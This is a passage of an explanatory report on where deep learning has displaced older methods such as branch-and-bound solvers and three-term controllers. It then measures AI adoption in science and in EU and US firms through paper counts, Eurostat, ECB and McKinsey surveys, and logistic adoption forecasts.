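Airlines use solvers to find the best way to assign crews to flights, and delivery firms use them to find the best routes. Many solvers use a method called branch and bound. Suppose a solver has found a route of 100 kilometres. It also solves an easier version of the problem, with some of the rules removed. The solution shows that no route can be shorter than 98 kilometres, so the route already found is at most 2 kilometres longer than necessary. The solver then splits the problem into smaller cases and discards any case that cannot contain a better route. When no cases remain, it has proved that the best route it found is the shortest possible.

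A neural network can propose a good route very quickly, but it can't guarantee how close that route is to the shortest one. In 2019 Wouter Kool and colleagues trained an attention network to plan routes through 100 random points. Its first answers were about 4.5 per cent longer than the shortest routes, and the best of 1,280 attempts was still about 2.3 per cent longer. Concorde, an exact program from the 1990s, usually solves problems of this size in under a second and proves that its route is the shortest. Researchers used it in 2006 to solve a problem with 85,900 points. Later networks have come closer to the shortest routes, but they don't provide this proof.

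Some learned methods have looked better than they are because they were compared with weak alternatives. In 2022 Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi re-examined a neural network designed to choose as many points as possible from a diagram, with no two chosen points joined by a line. A simple rule that starts with the least connected points found better answers in much less time.

Deep learning is more useful inside a solver. Good solvers spend a lot of time deciding which case to split next, and Maxime Gasse and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network can learn to imitate a slow but excellent rule for this choice. If the network chooses badly, the solver takes longer but still reaches a correct answer. Stockfish also uses its network inside a search, but that search cannot guarantee the best move.

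### Industrial control

The standard controller in a factory is even simpler than a tree. It measures the error e, the difference between a target and the actual value, and sets its output to

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. If a tank is 2 degrees too cold and K₁ is 5 per cent per degree, the first term opens the steam valve by 10 per cent. An engineer sets only three numbers, can often work out in advance whether the tank's temperature will settle, and can run the formula on a very cheap chip.

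To replace a conventional industrial controller, a neural network would have to learn the same behaviour from data, and the most informative data would come from faults that no plant owner wants to cause. A network can still improve on conventional control where many machines affect one another. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind reported that reinforcement learning had cut cooling energy use by about 9 per cent at one commercial site and 13 per cent at another, compared with the existing control program. The agent chose settings within limits set by engineers, and conventional controllers carried them out.

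Small neural networks can run fast enough for real-time control. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues used one to shape the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It adjusted the magnets 10,000 times a second, which is too fast for a large language model. But safety regulators ask for a convincing guarantee that a system will respond safely to every possible input, and small networks lack one.

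### What competition winners use

Entrants in prize competitions have less reason to favor a particular method than researchers publishing a new one, so their choices are useful evidence. *The State of Machine Learning Competitions*, a yearly review by the website ML Contests, reports that winners from 2022 to 2024 relied on deep networks for images and text. For tables and forecasts of sales or demand, they often used boosted trees, sometimes combined with networks. This fits the direct comparisons, although TabPFN's improved version came too late to affect those competitions.

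Contests are easier than ordinary work in some respects. The organisers have already decided what to predict, collected the data and chosen how to measure success. Entrants may combine dozens of models to improve a score by a fraction of a per cent, because they will not have to maintain the result. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard* describes a contest to detect harmful algae in lakes from satellite images. Afterwards, the company worked with NASA and public health officials to simplify the winning methods into a usable tool, CyFi. It runs boosted trees on numerical summaries of the images, so even a task that starts from pictures may not need a deep network if reliable measurements are scarce. Another contest, on recognising animals in wildlife videos, led to a deep-learning service that has processed more than a million images and videos.

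### The conditions for replacement

| Task | Older method | First clear win for deep learning | Routine use | What remains of the older method | Needs an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather | Physics-based models | 2022–2023 | Since 2025, alongside physics | Starting data, fine detail | No |
| Small and medium tables | Boosted trees | 2025 | Partial | Trees remain common | No |
| Chess | Search with a hand-written formula | 2017 | Since 2020 | The search | Yes, within a game |
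| Driving | Hand-written planning | 2024, in simulation | Driverless taxis | Checks on proposed paths | Yes |
| Drone racing | Optimal control | 2023 | Experimental | Motor control | Yes |
| Exact optimisation | Branch and bound | None where users need proof | Mostly inside solvers | Nearly everything | No |
| Industrial control | Three-term controller | 2022, for cooling | Rare | Nearly everything | Yes, usually a simple one |

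Plentiful data favours deep learning, but the data does not have to come from the task itself. TabPFN learned from synthetic tables, and the drones learned from a simulator. In weather and chess, the older method produced much of the training data, so a good older method can speed up its own replacement. Deep learning is at a disadvantage when examples are few and nobody can simulate more, as with rare faults in a chemical plant.

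Neural networks have the advantage on unstructured input, such as photographs, speech and free text, because people cannot write down what to look for. With tables, whoever chose the columns has already done much of that work, and tree-based models kept their lead there for a decade after networks had overtaken older methods at image recognition.

How much error a task can tolerate matters more than either factor. A temperature forecast that is one degree out is still useful, but a crew schedule that breaks the law on rest periods is not. Developers can often get around this by having another program catch the network's mistakes, as in the solvers and Waymo's cars, so the older method stays in use as the check. Deep learning also has an advantage where it needs less computation than the alternative. AIFS needs much less than a conventional weather model run on a supercomputer, though any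 network needs much more than a three-term controller.

In every row where the job needs an agent, a conventional method still searches among, checks or carries out the network's choices. An agent has more use for this support than a forecaster does, because its errors affect its later inputs. But whether a job needs a prediction or an agent does not fully determine whether deep learning has replaced older methods.

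Language-model agents such as Codex are not in the table because they had no older method to replace. Before them, no program could take a written request and repair software. They compete with people, and the harness around them is new code rather than code left over from an earlier system.

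## How fast are the sciences and businesses adopting it?

Adoption of deep learning is rising quickly in both science and business. Researchers and statistical offices measure adoption as the share of papers, firms or people that report any use of a technology. This covers uses that a list of replaced programs would miss, such as coding agents like Codex, which had no older program to replace. The present level of adoption is less certain, because recent surveys of firms give figures from about 20 per cent to nearly 90, depending on which firms were surveyed and what counted as use.

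### Searching papers for deep learning

Papers are rarely labeled by method, so researchers have to infer the methods from the text. Searching for "deep learning" misses papers that name only a particular kind of network, and it picks up papers that mention deep learning only in passing.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change*, used an algorithm that finds groups of words which tend to occur together. They ran it on the abstracts of about 130,000 computer-science papers from a large online archive. Two of the 28 groups, or topics, contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". Every word in a topic has a weight, which reflects how much it contributes to that topic. The researchers counted a paper as deep learning if, for either of these topics,

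S ≥ 0.5 × T

where S is the total weight of the topic's words that appear in the abstract, and T is the weight of the topic's heaviest word. If the heaviest word has a weight of 0.4, for example, an abstract needs words that add up to at least 0.2. The heaviest word is enough by itself, and so are two lighter words with weights of 0.12 and 0.1.

About 15,000 papers passed this test. They made up 3 per cent of the total before 2012 and 15 per cent afterwards, and the share rose in almost every branch of computer science, most visibly in computer vision. Klinger and colleagues concluded that deep learning was a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time, is used in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. The papers show clear growth but offer little evidence of use in many sectors, because they all came from computer science and closely related statistics, and many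 of the researchers were developing deep learning rather than applying it to something else.

For *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) searched a general database covering every field and found 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018 with at least one of 30 deep learning terms in the title, keywords or abstract. To choose the terms, they trained Word2Vec on 197,439 abstracts from computer science, mathematics and statistics. Word2Vec assigns each term a vector, and terms that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. They took the cluster of terms around "deep learning", removed single words and vague phrases, and kept the 30 most frequent.

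That total depends heavily on the list of search terms. A search for "deep learning" alone returned 15,085 publications, and adding "neural network" raised the number to 219,782. Some of the neural networks in these papers had only one layer between input and output, which few people would call deep today, and a few of the papers were about nerve cells. With the vague phrases left in, the search returned 639,317 publications. The growth trend is more reliable than the total, since the researchers saw similar growth when they used only terms that begin with "deep".

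By one count, in 2018 deep learning appeared in 2.6 per cent of publications in technology, a category that includes computer science. The share was about 1 per cent in the physical sciences and 0.3 per cent in the life sciences and biomedicine. Growth was fastest in the life sciences, at 47 per cent in a single year, compared with 18 per cent in technology.

Bianchini and colleagues also found that this was the second boom. In the first, around 2005, the number of papers grew by about 10 per cent a year, but growth then faltered until after 2010. During the first boom, researchers mostly cited theoretical work on what neural networks can compute, whereas in the second they cited demonstrations that deep networks worked on real images and text.

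Around 1990, about 70 per cent of the life-science papers in the sample appeared in journals that the database also classed as computer science. By 2018, the figure had fallen to about 20 per cent. This suggests that biologists and doctors had begun to use neural networks for their own questions, rather than just supplying computer scientists with data.

### Foundation models in half a million papers

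Both of these studies count papers that mention deep learning, whether or not the researchers used it. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate use from mention for foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and other people then adapt to many tasks. They collected 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 models released by 2024. For each citation, they took three sentences of the surrounding text and had a language model classify whether the researchers mentioned the foundation model as background, used it unchanged, or customised it with further training.

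Trišović and colleagues then corrected for the classifier's mistakes, which matter a great deal when few papers use a model. If 15 papers in 1,000 use one and a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 985, it adds about ten false cases and inflates the count by two-thirds. Without the correction, they would have overestimated adoption over the latest five years by 22 per cent, and customisation by 124 per cent.

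One study found that adoption of foundation models, meaning either use or customisation, rose from 0.06 per cent of scientific publications in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024, a 25-fold increase, or about 50 per cent a year. Another 2.5 per cent of publications in 2024 cited a foundation model only as background, so counting all citations would have put adoption at about 4 per cent. Such differences in method help explain why earlier estimates of AI use in science ranged from 5.3 per cent by 2021 to 0.75 per cent by 2025.

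Adoption varied widely by field. It reached 38 per cent in linguistics, 19 per cent in computer science and 4.3 per cent in engineering, and at least 1 per cent in 17 of the 23 fields. The linguistics figure is probably high partly because linguists study language models as well as use them. Chemistry and biology started from low levels, but their use of unmodified models rose by 162 and 107 per cent a year, respectively, in the three years to 2023.

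Scientists mostly used old, small models. In linguistics and chemistry, models were on average 3.3 years older than the papers that used them, and in physics they were 6 years older. Research often takes a year or two to reach publication, which explains only part of this delay. Nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, whereas nearly three-quarters of the models developers built that year had at least a billion. Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty discourage scientists from using larger models. Another likely reason is that many tasks do not need a large model. For example, a biologist counting cells in thousands of microscope images can get good results from a small network that runs on the laboratory's own computer.

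In 2024, image models still accounted for nearly half of all adoption and language models for 29 per cent. Language models were the most common type only in psychology, economics and linguistics. By 2024, scientists had adopted models with more than 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times in total, so the growth came mainly from networks that analyse data, and very little of it can have come from agents.

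The 1.5 per cent figure is a narrow measure because Trišović and colleagues counted a paper only if its authors cited the model they used, and could analyse only open-access papers, most of them in English. A chemist who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a manuscript or write a plotting script would seldom cite it. Papers from a laboratory that trained its own deep-learning network from scratch would not count either. But a model that authors cite as part of their method probably mattered to the result. The researchers compare their figure with microscopy, which by one estimate features in 36 per cent of biomedical studies, so even a very useful scientific tool may be absent from most papers.

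### Reused networks in the natural sciences

In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) studied how natural scientists use networks that somebody else has trained. They searched four large families of open-access journals for phrases such as "deep neural network" and "pre-trained model". After excluding uncited papers and papers from other fields, they analysed 6,956. A language model judged that 4,656 of these used deep learning and that 1,833 reused a pretrained network.

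The researchers selected only papers that contained phrases about deep learning, so the 67 per cent is not an adoption rate. The remaining third contained such a phrase but did not use the method, which is further evidence that keyword searches overstate use.

Among the papers that reused a network, 1,329, or nearly three-quarters, modified it for a different task. In Trišović and colleagues' data for 2023, only about a quarter of the papers that adopted a foundation model customised it (20,700, compared with 60,500 that used one unchanged). Much of the difference may come from how Synovic and colleagues searched for papers, because researchers who retrain a network are likely to write about its weights and call it "pre-trained", while those who only run a finished one may never use these words. The definitions also differ, since Synovic and colleagues counted any modification for a new task.

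About 61 per cent of the papers that reused a network applied it at the testing stage, to process experimental data. Only 3 per cent used one in forming a hypothesis. These shares are rough, because the researchers compared just 20 of the language model's answers with their own and adjusted their instructions until 90 per cent agreed. Still, the shares fit the citation evidence that scientists were using deep learning mainly for analysis and seldom to decide what to investigate.

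### What statistical offices ask firms

Firms do not publish papers about their methods, so statistical offices have to ask them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts a firm as a user if it reports using at least one AI technology from a list. It covers firms with at least ten employees and leaves out the financial sector. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the results for the whole EU:

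| Year | Share of EU firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.0% |

Adoption hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, then more than doubled over the next two years. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which let firms use AI without hiring specialists or collecting data. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) also puts adoption at 20 per cent in 2025.

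Adoption rates differ widely between EU countries. In Denmark, 42 per cent of firms used AI in 2025. Cyprus had more than tripled its rate from 2.6 per cent in 2021, but was further behind the EU average than it had been then.

The rise continued into 2026 in Germany, where the Federal Statistical Office reported that 26 per cent of firms used AI in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, put average adoption at 8.7 per cent in 2023, 14.2 per cent in 2024 and 20.2 per cent in 2025. These averages are very close to the EU's, but the two sets of figures are only partly independent because many EU countries are also OECD members and supply the same surveys to both.

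### Sectors and firm sizes

Firms whose main product is information have moved fastest. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, published by data.europa.eu using Eurostat data, reports that more than 60 per cent of EU firms in information and communication used AI in 2025. The figure was 40 per cent in professional and scientific services and 34 per cent among electricity companies and other utilities. In construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants, it was generally below 12 per cent. A software company can use a language model on its main product straight away, while a builder may find it useful only for estimates and letters.

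Firm size matters about as much as sector. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 28 per cent of large firms (at least 250 employees) used AI in 2021. By 2024 the share was about 41 per cent, according to the Eurostat data behind Dell'Anna and Yilmaz's *AI on the rise among European businesses* (2025). In 2025 it was about 55 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of firms with 10 to 49 employees. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (2026) found that smaller firms were behind in every country she examined.

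Part of this gap is simple arithmetic. A large firm has more employees and departments, so there are more chances that somebody in it uses AI. If each employee uses it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a firm with n employees has at least one user is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2 per cent, this comes to 18 per cent for a firm with 10 employees and more than 99 per cent for one with 250. The larger firm is far more likely to count as an adopter, even though both use AI equally intensively. Actual rates for large firms are much lower than the formula gives, because employees do not act independently and the person who fills in the questionnaire may not know what all of them do. Large firms also have real advantages, such as more data and specialist staff. But an adoption rate three times as high need not mean that AI does three times as much of the work.

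### Which kinds of AI?

Eurostat's question about types of AI comes closer than its headline figure to isolating deep learning. Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) lists seven types:

- machine learning for analysing data, with deep learning as the example
- service robots and autonomous vehicles
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- speech recognition
- image recognition
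- text mining, the analysis of written text
- generation of written or spoken language

Only the machine learning entry mentions deep learning, but it is a poor indicator of deep learning's use. A lender that predicts defaults with boosted trees, which are not deep learning, belongs in this category, while a firm that transcribes its meetings with a deep network belongs under speech recognition. The entries for speech, images and generated language are better indicators because deep networks are now the main method for these tasks. The workflow automation entry is the hardest to interpret because many such programs follow hand-written rules.

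Text mining was the most common type of AI in 2024, used by 6.9 per cent of EU firms, followed by language generation (5.4 per cent) and speech recognition (4.8 per cent), according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. All three had grown by at least two percentage points in a year. By 2025, about 12 per cent of firms used text mining, about 10 per cent used AI to generate images, video or audio, and 9 per cent used it to generate text, speech or code.

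If most firms that analyse text now use language models to do it, between 12 and 20 per cent of EU firms knowingly used deep learning in 2025. The lower figure is the share of firms that used text mining, and the upper figure is the share that used any kind of AI. Some text-mining software still counts keywords, so even the lower figure could be slightly too high, but text mining has grown rapidly since 2023, so newer tools probably account for most of it.

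The list has also changed, as the 2025 results include generating images, video or audio, which the older Dutch version does not. A shop that used AI only to generate images for its advertisements could have answered "no" under the older list and "yes" under the newer one. This may have added a little to the rise between 2024 and 2025, though many firms that generate images probably generate text as well.

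National figures broadly agree with the EU's. In Ireland, 20.2 per cent of firms used AI in 2025, most commonly for text or data mining (10.8 per cent) and language generation (9.3 per cent), according to CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*. INE, Spain's statistics office, reports that about 35 per cent of the firms that use AI apply machine learning to data analysis and about 30 per cent use AI to recognise objects or people in images. Eurostat found that 2 per cent of EU firms used machine learning to analyse their own large datasets in 2020, according to The Nomad Today. A small share of firms was therefore already using this older kind of AI before ChatGPT.

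### How a change of question doubled a result

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses about their recent activity. In 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in August 2025.

Late in 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, and by the end of the year about 18 per cent of businesses said they used it. This was nearly double the share recorded a few months earlier under the old question, but the jump between the two series mostly reflects the new wording. For example, a restaurant that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have said no to the old question, because it does not produce job advertisements for its customers, and yes to the new one.

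The American figure of 18 per cent is hard to compare with the EU's 20 per cent because the American survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which are the majority and tend to use less AI. It also covers AI use only in the previous two weeks. American adoption among firms of the size Eurostat surveys could therefore be well above the EU's.

### Why other surveys find 70 or 90 per cent

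The European Central Bank (ECB) found that about 70 per cent of firms in the euro area use AI, and the consulting firm McKinsey found that nearly 90 per cent of organisations do. Neither figure necessarily contradicts Eurostat's 20 per cent.

McKinsey's sample is very different. Its 2025 online survey had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, 38 per cent of whom worked for organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue. Hardly any European firms are that large. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. An organisation counts as a user if it regularly uses AI in at least one business function, which almost any company with thousands of employees will do. The 90 per cent is therefore believable for large organisations, but it is weak evidence about typical firms.

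The weight that a survey gives each firm can change the result even if every firm gives the same answer. Suppose small firms make up 83 per cent of all firms and employ a quarter of the workers, medium-sized firms make up 14 per cent and employ another quarter, and large firms make up 3 per cent and employ the remaining half. Let their adoption rates be 17, 30 and 55 per cent, which is roughly what Eurostat found in 2025. If every firm counts equally, average adoption is

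(0.83 × 17) + (0.14 × 30) + (0.03 × 55) ≈ 20 per cent

If each firm counts in proportion to its workers, the average becomes

(0.25 × 17) + (0.25 × 30) + (0.50 × 55) ≈ 39 per cent

The ECB's regular survey of firms uses the second kind of weighting. If its AI figure does too, this could explain much of the gap between 20 and 70 per cent.

Most of the remaining difference between the two surveys probably comes from the threshold for counting as an AI user and the wording of the questions. Only 7 per cent of euro-area firms told the ECB that they made significant use of AI, so most of the 70 per cent that reported using it use it only a little. Eurostat asks about named technologies, and a manager whose staff sometimes consult a chatbot may not recognise this as "natural language generation" and may answer no to every item.

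A Eurobarometer survey from October 2026 falls between these results. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), 42 per cent of participating small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management, and another 21 per cent planned to. Algorithmic management means software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or judge performance. It need not involve AI, so a company with an ordinary scheduling program could have counted as a user.

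| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Businesses of all sizes with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Firms with at least 10 employees | Any technology on a list | 20% |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies | AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
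| ECB | Firms in the euro area | Any level of use | About 70% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | People at organisations in 105 countries, many of them large | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Eurostat's series is the best of these for judging how fast adoption is growing in Europe, because it covers a representative sample and its question has changed only slightly. The ECB's figure is probably closer to the truth about how many firms have any contact with AI. The worst choice would be to compare an early result from one survey with a later result from another. For example, setting Eurostat's 13.5 per cent for 2024 beside McKinsey's figure for 2025 would wrongly suggest that nearly every firm had taken up AI in a year.

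In 2024, 1.5 per cent of papers and 13.5 per cent of EU firms counted as adopters, but these figures do not show that scientists are slower to adopt AI than businesses. A paper counted only if it cited a foundation model used in that work, whereas a firm counted if it used any kind of AI for any purpose. A whole university would almost certainly count as an adopter under the Eurostat measure used for firms.

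### How much do adopters use it?

An adoption rate gives the same weight to a bakery that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot and to OpenAI, where researchers rely heavily on coding agents. The total amount of work that AI does in an economy depends on three quantities:

total use = number of firms × adoption rate × average use per adopter

Between 2024 and 2025, the EU's adoption rate rose by about 48 per cent. If the average adopter's use stayed the same, total use also rose by about 48 per cent, but if average use doubled, total use nearly tripled. Average use could also have fallen even if every existing adopter increased its use, because new adopters tend to use a new technology lightly.

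The ECB's figures suggest that average use is low. If 70 per cent of firms use AI and 7 per cent use it significantly, only one in ten of the firms using it is a heavy user. Eurobarometer similarly found that most companies using AI or algorithmic management did so in a limited and experimental way. Only 2 per cent reported fully automated decisions.

Many firms also do little more than buy a product. In 2021, 53 per cent of the EU firms that used AI had bought ready-made software or systems, according to Eurostat. Such products are easy to start using, and just as easy to abandon or use only occasionally. A firm that trains a network on its own records has made a larger commitment, but each kind of firm counts as one adopter.

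McKinsey asked separately about agents, which it describes as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. In 2025, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10 per cent were scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. So even in a sample with an unusual number of large companies, about a quarter of the organisations that used AI had moved beyond trials of agents, usually in only a small part of their work.

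The largest companies were ahead in adopting agents, as they were with AI in general. Nearly half of respondents at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue said they had begun to scale AI across the business, compared with 29 per cent at companies with less than $100 million. A large company can spread the cost of adapting an agent to its systems over thousands of employees. It also has more places to try any new technology, which makes it more likely to count as an adopter and may explain some of its lead.

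Surveys of individuals partly fill the gap, because they include people who use AI without their employer's knowledge. According to data.europa.eu, 32.7 per cent of people in the EU had used generative AI (tools that create text, images or other content on demand) in the previous three months. The figure was 64 per cent among those aged 16 to 24 and 7 per cent among those aged 65 to 74. Roughly a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 had used it for work. But these figures have the same weakness as those for firms, since they count a person who asked one question in three months the same as someone who uses the tool all day.

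### Chatbots, agents and networks that nobody reports

None of the official surveys counts deep learning separately. They cover "AI", which includes boosted trees, hand-written automation rules and, in Eurobarometer's case, software with no AI in it. Their results therefore overstate the adoption of deep learning, though by less each year, because most of the recent growth has come from tools that generate or analyse language.

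Adoption statistics are even less informative about agents. Eurostat's list has no entry for agents, so a firm whose programmers hand whole repairs to Codex and a firm that asks a chatbot to suggest one line of code would both report that they generate code, though the second may have no interest in agents. Adoption statistics cited in support of a forecast about capable agents therefore show mainly that firms are willing to use the underlying models. McKinsey asks about agents directly, but the answers depend on what each respondent considers an agent, and software companies have begun to use the word for products that do much less than Codex.

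The surveys also miss much of the deep learning that firms use. Firms tend to report tools they chose to introduce, and can easily overlook a neural network inside another company's product. A shop's bank may use one to screen card payments for fraud, and a haulage company's drivers may dictate messages to their phones. A wind-farm operator who buys forecasts based on AIFS depends on deep learning without running a network. If the surveys counted such uses, voice search on Android phones alone would probably have made most firms in Europe adopters years before Eurostat's figure reached 8 per cent.

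## How far and how fast is it likely to spread?

To forecast adoption from a few years of figures, researchers have to assume how growth will change as adoption rises, and they usually assume an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first because few firms have seen the technology work, speeds up as more of them have a competitor or supplier to copy, and slows again when most firms with a use for the technology already have it.

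### Fitting a curve to European firms

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. If A is the share of firms that use AI and K is the ceiling, the highest share that will ever use it, then

growth rate of A = r × A × (1 − A/K)

where r is a constant. It follows that A / (K − A), the number of users for every firm that has yet to adopt, rises by the same factor every year.

Suppose K is 100 per cent, so that every EU firm with at least ten employees will eventually use AI. Eurostat figures reported by Cyprus Mail show that 13.5 per cent of these firms used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The ratio of users to non-users therefore grew by a factor of 1.6, from 13.5/86.5 = 0.156 to 20/80 = 0.25. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 1 in three years (0.25 × 1.6³ ≈ 1), which means half of firms will use AI in about 2028. If the calculation starts from 2021, when 7.7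 per cent of firms used AI, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.32 a year, and half of firms will use AI in about 2030.

The next table repeats both calculations with lower ceilings.

| Ceiling | Half of firms (2024–2025 trend) | Half of firms (2021–2025 trend) | Share in 2030 (2024–2025 trend) | Share in 2030 (2021–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2028 | 2030 | 73% | 50% |
| 80% | 2028 | 2031 | 64% | 47% |
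| 60% | 2029 | 2032 | 53% | 42% |
| 40% | Never | Never | 39% | 34% |

The ceiling on adoption is very hard to estimate from early data. Extrapolating the 2024–2025 trend gives an adoption rate of about 27 per cent in 2026 if the ceiling is 40 per cent, and 29 per cent if it is 100 per cent. A small change in the questionnaire could produce a difference of that size.

If adoption has a ceiling of 100 per cent, neither trend fits all the past figures. The faster one implies that under 4 per cent of firms used AI in 2021, about half the true rate, while the slower one implies nearly 13 per cent in 2023, when the survey found 8 per cent. The figures probably combine the end of a slow adoption curve for specialised machine learning with the start of a faster one for generative tools.

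*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, a release from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports that 37 per cent of German firms used AI in 2026, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The faster trend would have taken Germany to 36 per cent and the slower one to 32. This early evidence favours the faster trend, though it comes from only one country. The date when half of firms use AI also depends on the survey. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, gives a figure of 57 per cent, which would mean that German firms have already passed the halfway point.

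Other countries are much further behind. In Romania, 5.2 per cent of businesses used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Even at the faster rate, Romania would need more than five years to reach Denmark's 2025 level of 42 per cent. An average across countries at such different stages rises more gradually than any single country's curve, so a steep European curve is likely to flatten somewhat.

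The German survey also gives some idea of how far adoption could spread. Destatis found that only 18 per cent of the firms not using AI in 2026 had considered it, so about 52 per cent of all German firms had neither used AI nor considered using it. If every firm that had considered AI adopted it and no others did, adoption would stop at 48 per cent. But 73 per cent of large firms already used AI, so a low limit on overall adoption would have to be due to small firms.

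According to etailment's *KI-Nutzung 2026* (2026), 42 per cent of Germans aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, and another 42 per cent saw no need for it. Such views can change. In OECD countries, internet use among people aged 55 to 74 rose from 58 per cent in 2015 to 87 per cent in 2025, according to IT-Online.

### Do organisations or machines set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. They accept that methods are improving quickly, but think organisations, safety requirements and regulation limit the pace of the other two, however capable the models become.

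Their evidence on safety comes from about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, and none uses a transformer. Caution is understandable after cases like the sepsis warning system sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised.

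Developers also learn slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, because each new version had to be safe enough to collect the next batch of data on real roads. Even in ordinary offices, much of what employees know isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

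Economic theory gives a further reason to expect delay. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a feedback loop in general-purpose technologies, the category in which Klinger and colleagues placed deep learning. Improvements in the technology prompt its users to invent new products and ways of working, which enlarge the market and make further improvements worthwhile. The loop can be slow to start, since users may wait for the technology to improve while its makers wait for customers. Much of the benefit comes from the users' own inventions, which the makers cannot supply.

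People who expect faster diffusion think agents could do much of this work themselves. A firm can use an agent that appears in its existing software without installing new machinery. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if models were as capable as people, firms would find them easier to take on than new employees, because they could read all of a company's files and messages within minutes. He therefore saw the slow uptake as a sign that the models still lacked important abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge is a partial answer, because an agent can't read what nobody has written down. But new employees also start without that knowledge and learn it on the job, which today's agents do poorly because their weights stay fixed.

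oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a different objection, that gradual effects at first do not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. The logistic curve illustrates the point, since its early part looks gradual whether r is high or low.

The reasons German firms give for not using AI allow a rough test of the two positions. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 65 per cent said they lacked the knowledge and 47 per cent said it was incompatible with their existing equipment and software. A good agent could help with both. But 61 per cent were worried about data protection and 60 per cent were unsure of the legal consequences, and an agent that reads every company file makes the worry about data protection worse. Fewer firms, 36 per cent, cited cost. Cost ranked higher in the October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, where half of the companies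 named high investment costs as a barrier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. So agents could remove some obstacles quickly, but firms would still need lawyers, regulators and managers to deal with the others.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the benefits took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, so they gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to follow the order of production. They also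 had to train workers differently and give them more freedom.

By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. On the faster European trend, AI use would take about six years to rise that much. But Eurostat counts any use of AI, whereas David measured the share of power that electric motors supplied.

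The same difficulty affects comparisons with computers and the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, uses nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 to compare adoption of each technology the same number of years after its first mass-market product. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports their early finding that nearly 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer after three.

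Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot for free. They also point out that most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024. A family that had paid for a computer was likely to use it more. Generative AI may therefore have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use, though nobody has comparable figures for both.

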